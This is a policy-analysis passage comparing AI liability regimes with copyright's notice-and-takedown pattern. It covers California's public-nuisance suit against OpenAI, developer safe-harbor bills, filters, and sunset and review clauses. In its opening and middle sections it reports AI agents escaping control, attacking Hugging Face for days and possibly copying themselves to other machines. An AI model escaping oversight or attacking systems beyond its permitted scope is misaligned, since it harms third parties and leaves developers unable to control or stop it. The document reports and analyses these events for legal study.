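On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

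The suit relies on two old bodies of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The law also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, potentially including SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the front page of the complaint cites only the two older bodies of law. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them.

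OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over chatbot harms, according to Boone.

Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. The court's standard resembles the inducement test from Grokster, but it came from earlier nuisance cases. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, saying that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That objection doesn't apply to the case against OpenAI, which concerns the company's own agents on its own computers. The complaint is more like one about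 a factory that leaks chemicals than one about a product that customers misuse. The limits on secondary liability in Cox don't apply for the same reason.

### Safe harbors for developers

Bills that offer AI developers a "safe harbor" look much more like copyright law. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its AI to serve a client and the AI makes a mistake. In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behavior, and tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud. Congress did not pass the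 bill in 2025.

California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the Attorney General approve private organizations to certify AI systems. An early version of the bill would have let developers use certification to help defend themselves when someone used their models to injure people or damage property. The bill did not become law that year, but in May 2026 Wilf-Townsend recommended that lawmakers consider a similar approach, with "independent verification organizations" and clear safe harbors, so that companies would not have to wait years for courts.

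A broader Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill. It is separate from SB 315, the Illinois law that Transformer lists beside SB 53, which requires disclosure.

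Like Section 512, all three proposals offer legal protection in return for meeting optional conditions. But lawmakers had also used this approach outside copyright. In 1995, three years before the DMCA, Congress gave companies a safe harbor from investors' lawsuits over business forecasts. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard a defense to data breach suits. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 offers a similar defense to companies that substantially follow the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. The Texas law resembles Ohio's much more closely than anything in copyright.

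The conditions for protection also differ. Section 512 protects a host that responds properly to a complaint, whereas the AI bills would protect a developer for publishing documents or passing an inspection before anyone is hurt. None of the bills has a takedown or counter-notice procedure. The RISE Act's 30-day update requirement would make developers act on new knowledge, but they could comply by describing a fault without fixing it. Section 512 also covers what a host's users post, while the RISE Act would cover errors in the developer's own product. The RISE Act is probably most similar to the rule in drug law that a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors.

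The proposals therefore take little from Section 512 except perhaps the term "safe harbor", which copyright lawyers made familiar. Older safe harbors and professional liability explain the proposals at least as well as Section 512 does, unless a sponsor's notes or testimony show otherwise.

### The ancestry of each regime

| Regime | Documented or likely models | Borrowing from copyright disputes | Evidence about its origins |
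|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | The expert report that Newsom requested; developers' voluntary frameworks | None apparent | Very strong: the statute's findings credit both |
| **RAISE Act** | SB 53; cybersecurity deadlines | None apparent | Strong on SB 53, moderate on the deadlines |
| **EU Code, safety chapter** | Article 55 of the AI Act; voluntary frameworks; medical device reporting | None; copyright has its own chapter | Strong, though the link to medical devices rests on matching deadlines |
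| **EU high-risk duties** | EU product safety law | None apparent | Very strong: the Act's preamble refers to it |
| **US medical devices and vehicles** | Statutes of 1976 and 1966 | None in the safety rules, though copyright law affects who may repair devices | Very strong: the same statutes still apply |
| **Chatbot and social media suits** | Product liability, negligence and consumer protection | None apparent | Strong: plaintiffs plead these claims |
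| **California v. OpenAI** | Unfair competition and public nuisance | None apparent | Very strong: the complaint cites both |
| **First Amendment limits on AI disclosure laws** | Cases on compelled commercial speech | Possible, if a ruling on AB 2013 weakens safety laws | Weak until the Ninth Circuit rules |
| **Developer safe harbor bills** | Older safe harbors, certification schemes and the drug-warning rule | Perhaps the name and the general bargain | Moderate: mostly resemblance, with no direct proof |

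## Would the creative-industry pattern suit high-stakes AI?

Lawmakers have so far taken little from copyright law for their AI safety rules, but they could take more. Lyons would extend the Cox ruling's reasoning to technologies in general, and the White House has asked Congress to protect developers from penalties for what other people do with their models.

The creative industries' disputes produced a pattern with four main parts. The injured person complains, and no public agency has to act. The company responds after the harm has begun, by removing something or defending a lawsuit. It is liable for other people's wrongs only if it knew about them or, since Cox, intended them. It then settles the matter with money, either by paying damages or by buying a license that makes the same use lawful in future.

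This description fits Section 512, the file-sharing cases and most of the AI settlements fairly well, but it doesn't fit some rules from those disputes. Actors must consent before a studio scans them, and Anthropic's filter should stop Claude from printing lyrics in the first place.

The creative-industry pattern works because four things are usually true of a pirated song. The owner mostly loses income, so money can make up for the loss. The owner notices in time to limit the loss, often with the help of software. The owner can identify the exact file, and the company can delete it. Even in music, the last condition failed with Napster, which could not delete songs stored on its users' computers.

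### Four cases

If someone posts a fake nude image of Maya, she can give the platform the image's address, the platform can delete it, and matching software can catch identical copies. But she may not find it for days, and nobody can retrieve the copies that strangers have saved. A license fee would not remedy the harm, because she would never have licensed such an image. Timing can matter even more in politics. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Removing it after election day could not have changed any votes it had influenced.

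A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In March 2023, soon after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights for download through BitTorrent. The files were easy to identify, and Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it couldn't stop people from passing the files to one another. That model was weak by today's standards, but Meta would have had no better way to recall a dangerous one. A thief can also alter the weights with a little further training so that matching software no longer recognizes them. If the stolen model causes damage, the thief probably can't pay for it.

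A diagnostic error is difficult for a different reason, which is that no patient can tell from one case that the program is at fault. If 300 hospitals use a program that sometimes misses a certain kind of tumor, each hospital sees only a few missed tumors, which also happen without software, so nobody may ever complain. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed it at their hospital. They needed the records of more than 27,000 patients to show this. Kolt and colleagues point out that a minor defect in a general-purpose model can spread to the many products built on it, so hospitals with different suppliers could have the same error.

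Once somebody finds the fault, the maker can correct the program everywhere, which is easier than recalling a physical product. But if makers were liable only for faults they knew about, they would benefit from never comparing the program's results across hospitals. Ordinary negligence law avoids this problem because a maker is held to what a careful maker would have found.

The attack on Hugging Face partly fits the pattern, since OpenAI could stop its own agents and, according to California's complaint, the victim told OpenAI about the attack. OpenAI would have had much less control over an agent that had copied itself to other people's machines. The rules on knowledge and intent also fit badly, because judges developed them for companies whose customers commit the wrong, and no customer was involved here. An attack on a network can also spread beyond its first target. Kolt and colleagues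 give the example of a power failure that cuts internet connections, causing more power failures.

### What a delay costs

The number of views a fake image gets depends heavily on when it is stopped. Suppose an image gets 1,000 views an hour. If the victim reports it after 12 hours and the platform removes it 48 hours later, the limit under the Take It Down Act, it will have had 60,000 views. A filter that stopped 90 percent of such images at upload would cut the average to 6,000, since the images it missed would still get 60,000 views each.

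Faster removal helps less. If the platform took 20 hours, about as long as X took to act on copyright complaints in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the image would get 32,000 views. Even instant removal would leave the 12,000 views it got before the victim found it. Posts often get most of their views early, so the calculation probably overstates how much removal helps.

If a harm is complete in two hours and nobody sends a notice until ten hours after that, no improvement in the takedown procedure would affect it. The filter would still prevent nine such harms in ten. That would be a great improvement for fake images, but nobody would accept it as the only protection for a power grid.

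Filters also block things that nobody would have complained about. If 100 of every million uploads are fakes of this kind, and the filter catches 90 of them but wrongly blocks 1 percent of other uploads, it would block about 10,000 lawful images.

### The case for the pattern

Those 10,000 images are the best reason to wait for complaints. A filter or licensing requirement is a form of prior restraint, meaning it stops an activity before anyone has shown that it is harmful. Under the creative-industry pattern, a developer can release a product without permission, and the law intervenes only where somebody objects. The government needs few inspectors, but much of the work falls on victims, who have to find the harm and report it.

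Lawsuits also force companies to reveal facts. Authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta revealed that both companies had downloaded books from pirate libraries, when no AI law in force required them to disclose it. Judges who wait for a dispute also know that the problem before them is real, though Solow-Niederman warns that it may not be typical.

Advance rules also have weaknesses. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) examines laws that require companies to assess and reduce dangers, usually before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Kaminski has recommended some of these tools and still sees good reasons to use them, but argues that lawmakers have borrowed them from environmental and safety law without noticing the problems that came with them.

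One problem is that such laws usually assume people will use the technology, so the regulator tries to fix a system that perhaps nobody should use. They also work best on measurable dangers. According to a source Kaminski cites, the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not put a number on the risk. Numbers can also obscure political choices. When officials used animal studies of carcinogens to set limits for people, they settled on a factor of one hundred, which was more a policy decision than a scientific finding. Kaminski expects the same trouble when private standards bodies decide what counts as a "fair" AI system.

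Rules set in advance often leave injured people without compensation. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred an injured patient's claims under state law. The ruling covers devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, which most AI devices have not, but it shows how a safety law can remove a victim's remedy. Kaminski adds that regulators learn from lawsuits what is going wrong. Without them, an agency that wants to keep its rules current has to rely more on the companies it regulates, which may then gain too much influence over it.

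In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Howell (2024) argues that rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns how to use generative AI. Howell prefers rules for particular uses to general ones.

### The case against it

The learning that Howell describes depends on courts deciding cases while the answers still matter, and Wilf-Townsend thinks courts are too slow for this. By May 2026, the New York Times's 2023 suit against OpenAI had more than 1,300 docket entries and seemed nowhere near a decision. Early that year, while the lawyers argued over Microsoft's logs and an expert's deposition, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Wilf-Townsend calculates that if the AI investments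 four companies planned for 2026 were a country's output, they would rank 25th in the world, just below Sweden's. Because of growth on this scale, Wilf-Townsend argues, the delay has "loaded the dice" in favor of developers. Wilf-Townsend objects to the delay despite hoping for the likely result, which is that training will turn out to be fair use.

The evidence for this effect is suggestive. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, an AI developer, four months after Wilf-Townsend wrote, but Ross had closed years earlier and no large business depended on the outcome. On the other hand, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but said that most training on copyrighted books is probably illegal.

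Courts can also move quickly when they choose to. Record labels sued Napster in December 1999, and an injunction had shut it down by July 2001. In 2026, Anthropic won a fast preliminary injunction against the Defense Department, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend agrees that judges have the tools to decide AI cases sooner. But even a preliminary injunction usually needs a plaintiff who has noticed the harm, and the hospital case has none.

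Kaminski, who is critical of advance rules, also explains why lawsuits over AI are hard to win. Victims may be unable to show how an opaque system caused an injury, or that its programmers could have foreseen it. Experts are expensive. Some harms, such as a greater risk of identity theft, have not fully occurred by the time the victim needs to sue. Copyright owners avoid several of these obstacles because they can often compare two texts and US law lets them claim damages without proving a loss. Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment to authors is therefore a poor guide to what patients could win over a faulty AI diagnosis.

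Payment also deters less as the possible harm grows. Kolt (2024) argued that AI developers are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause. If a company with $50 billion in assets caused $500 billion in damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of it.

Kolt and colleagues also argue that when a harm spreads through connected systems, each delay multiplies it, while the losses from acting early often just add up. If a fault reaches twice as many systems every day, a regulator who waits ten days will find about a thousand times as many affected. Ten days of an unnecessary restriction do only ten times as much damage as one day. This helps answer the usual objection to precaution, that it gives up too much to avoid uncertain dangers. The argument applies well to an agent loose on a network but less well to the diagnostic program,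 whose errors increase steadily with the number of patients. Kolt and colleagues leave it to later work to determine which AI systems behave in which way.

Howell is still right that nobody can write a test for an unknown danger. But some useful precautions require no prediction, such as keeping the ability to shut a system down, releasing it to a few users first, and reporting near misses. The theft of weights is also a known danger. Advance rules make the most sense for harms like these, where a complaint would come too late to help. Complaints and lawsuits can still compensate victims and help find what the rules missed, provided the safety law does not bar the lawsuits.

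### Keeping an early rule open to change

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Later the effects are clear, but people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Kaminski notes that part of the early problem is that companies know far more than regulators do. Abiri warns against waiting, citing search engines and social media, which went unregulated for decades.

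Legislators can ease the dilemma by writing early rules that are easier to revise or contain, most simply by limiting their scope. A narrow scope doesn't stop lawmakers from borrowing a rule's ideas, as they did with Section 512, which covers only copyright. But because of that limit, Congress had to decide separately what to do about intimate images. Narrow rules can also leave gaps. Kaminski warns that when a law sorts AI systems into sharply different categories, as the EU's does, a system just outside a category may escape regulation entirely.

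A legislature can also state that a rule implies nothing about matters it does not cover. Section 512 has such a clause about companies that fail to qualify for the safe harbor, but for years lower courts still moved contributory liability closer to the safe harbor's conditions. A similar clause in an AI copyright law might state that meeting the law's conditions is no evidence of reasonable care in medicine. The clause would probably help in court, but it couldn't bind a foreign legislature or a company that reuses its copyright complaint system in other fields.

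A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. A temporary exception to EU privacy rules lets online services voluntarily scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers extended it in 2024. In March 2026 the Parliament asked for a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission had proposed, but talks with the member states failed. The Parliament then rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception lapsed on April 3, leaving services without a specific EU legal basis for scanning, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026). In July the EU revived it until April 2028, this time excluding encrypted messages, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

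The deadline forced a real argument and produced a narrower rule, as its designers could have hoped. It also left a gap of more than three months in a child protection measure, and the permanent law is still under negotiation. Other sunset clauses achieve less. For example, in 1988 Congress gave satellite companies a temporary license to carry broadcast television, renewed it repeatedly for three decades, and made a narrower version permanent in 2019.

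Sunset clauses suit grants of immunity better than they suit rules on high-stakes AI. Companies lose their protection when a safe harbor lapses, which gives them a strong reason to negotiate a new one. But if a safety duty lapses, the public loses protection and companies can simply wait.

Review clauses are milder, because the rule stays in force while somebody studies it. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 required the Commission to report on it every two years from 2003 and to consider whether Europe needed rules on notice-and-takedown procedures. The EU did not adopt detailed general rules on them until the Digital Services Act in 2022. In the United States, nobody comprehensively reviewed Section 1201, the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks, for nearly twenty years. When the Copyright Office did, it recommended keeping the basic framework but adding permanent exemptions for purposes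 such as repairing devices (*Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201*, 2017), but people who repair devices still depend on temporary ones.

AI rules already include several ways to adapt, but a rule that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. Kolt and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act would be difficult to amend as a whole but lets officials update certain parts. They also noted that a 2023 American executive order on AI safety was easy to change, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even the AI Act proved less rigid than they expected, since the EU postponed its high-risk duties in 2026 before they took effect.

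### The DMCA's three-yearly exemptions

Section 1201 shows how periodic rulemaking, another of these devices, has worked. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Congress meant this as a "fail-safe" for lawful uses that the ban would otherwise obstruct, but it has become much more than that. Smith, testifying for the Copyright Office in 2020, told senators that software in everyday products had connected the section to activities copyright had never affected, such as getting personal data from a medical device or repairing a tractor.

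At first, the DMCA exemption process made useful exemptions hard to keep. Each one expired after three years, and supporters had to prove their whole case again. In 2012 the Librarian of Congress refused to continue an exemption that let people unlock their phones for use with another carrier. Techdirt's *Copyright Office Will Renew Previous DMCA Exemptions Without Much Fuss* (2017) recounts that, after a public outcry, Congress passed a law on phone unlocking but left Section 1201 unchanged.

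The Office then made renewal much easier by letting supporters file a short statement that the need for an exemption continues, according to Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Office Releases Results of Section 1201 Study* (2017). In the 2024 round, the Office recommended renewing every exemption for which it received a petition, according to the Federal Register (2024). But nobody petitioned to renew the exemption that let players with physical disabilities use alternative game controls, so it lapsed. A process that relies on petitions works best for groups that have lawyers and a reason to track filing deadlines.

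New exemptions have tended to be narrow. In 2024 repair advocates asked for one covering commercial and industrial equipment, with support from the Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission. They got one covering only the machines that shops and restaurants use to prepare food. The exemptions are also hard to read. *Copyright Office issues 1201 report* (2017), a post on Rebecca Tushnet's blog, questioned whether a simpler application process would help if people still needed a lawyer to understand the exemptions. The exemption process also can't legalize the sale of tools for breaking digital locks, so people with an exemption may have no lawful way to buy the tools they need to use it. AAU (2016), an association of research universities, joined other education groups in asking Congress and the Copyright Office to fix this.

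The exemption process worked least well for AI. The Copyright Office opposed the 2024 request from AI trustworthiness researchers, even though a Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions supported an exemption and accepted their evidence that Section 1201 was discouraging their work. The Librarian followed the Office but wrote that the section is "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and urged Congress to take up those issues. Regular review allowed small changes to the rule, but copyright officials still had to treat the question as one about copyright.

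The current round shows how this can affect safety. The U.S. Copyright Office will treat the contested exemption for repairing medical devices as a new request, so its supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February. If supporters fail, the exemption will end in October 2027, and hospitals could again face copyright claims for bypassing locks on their own equipment.
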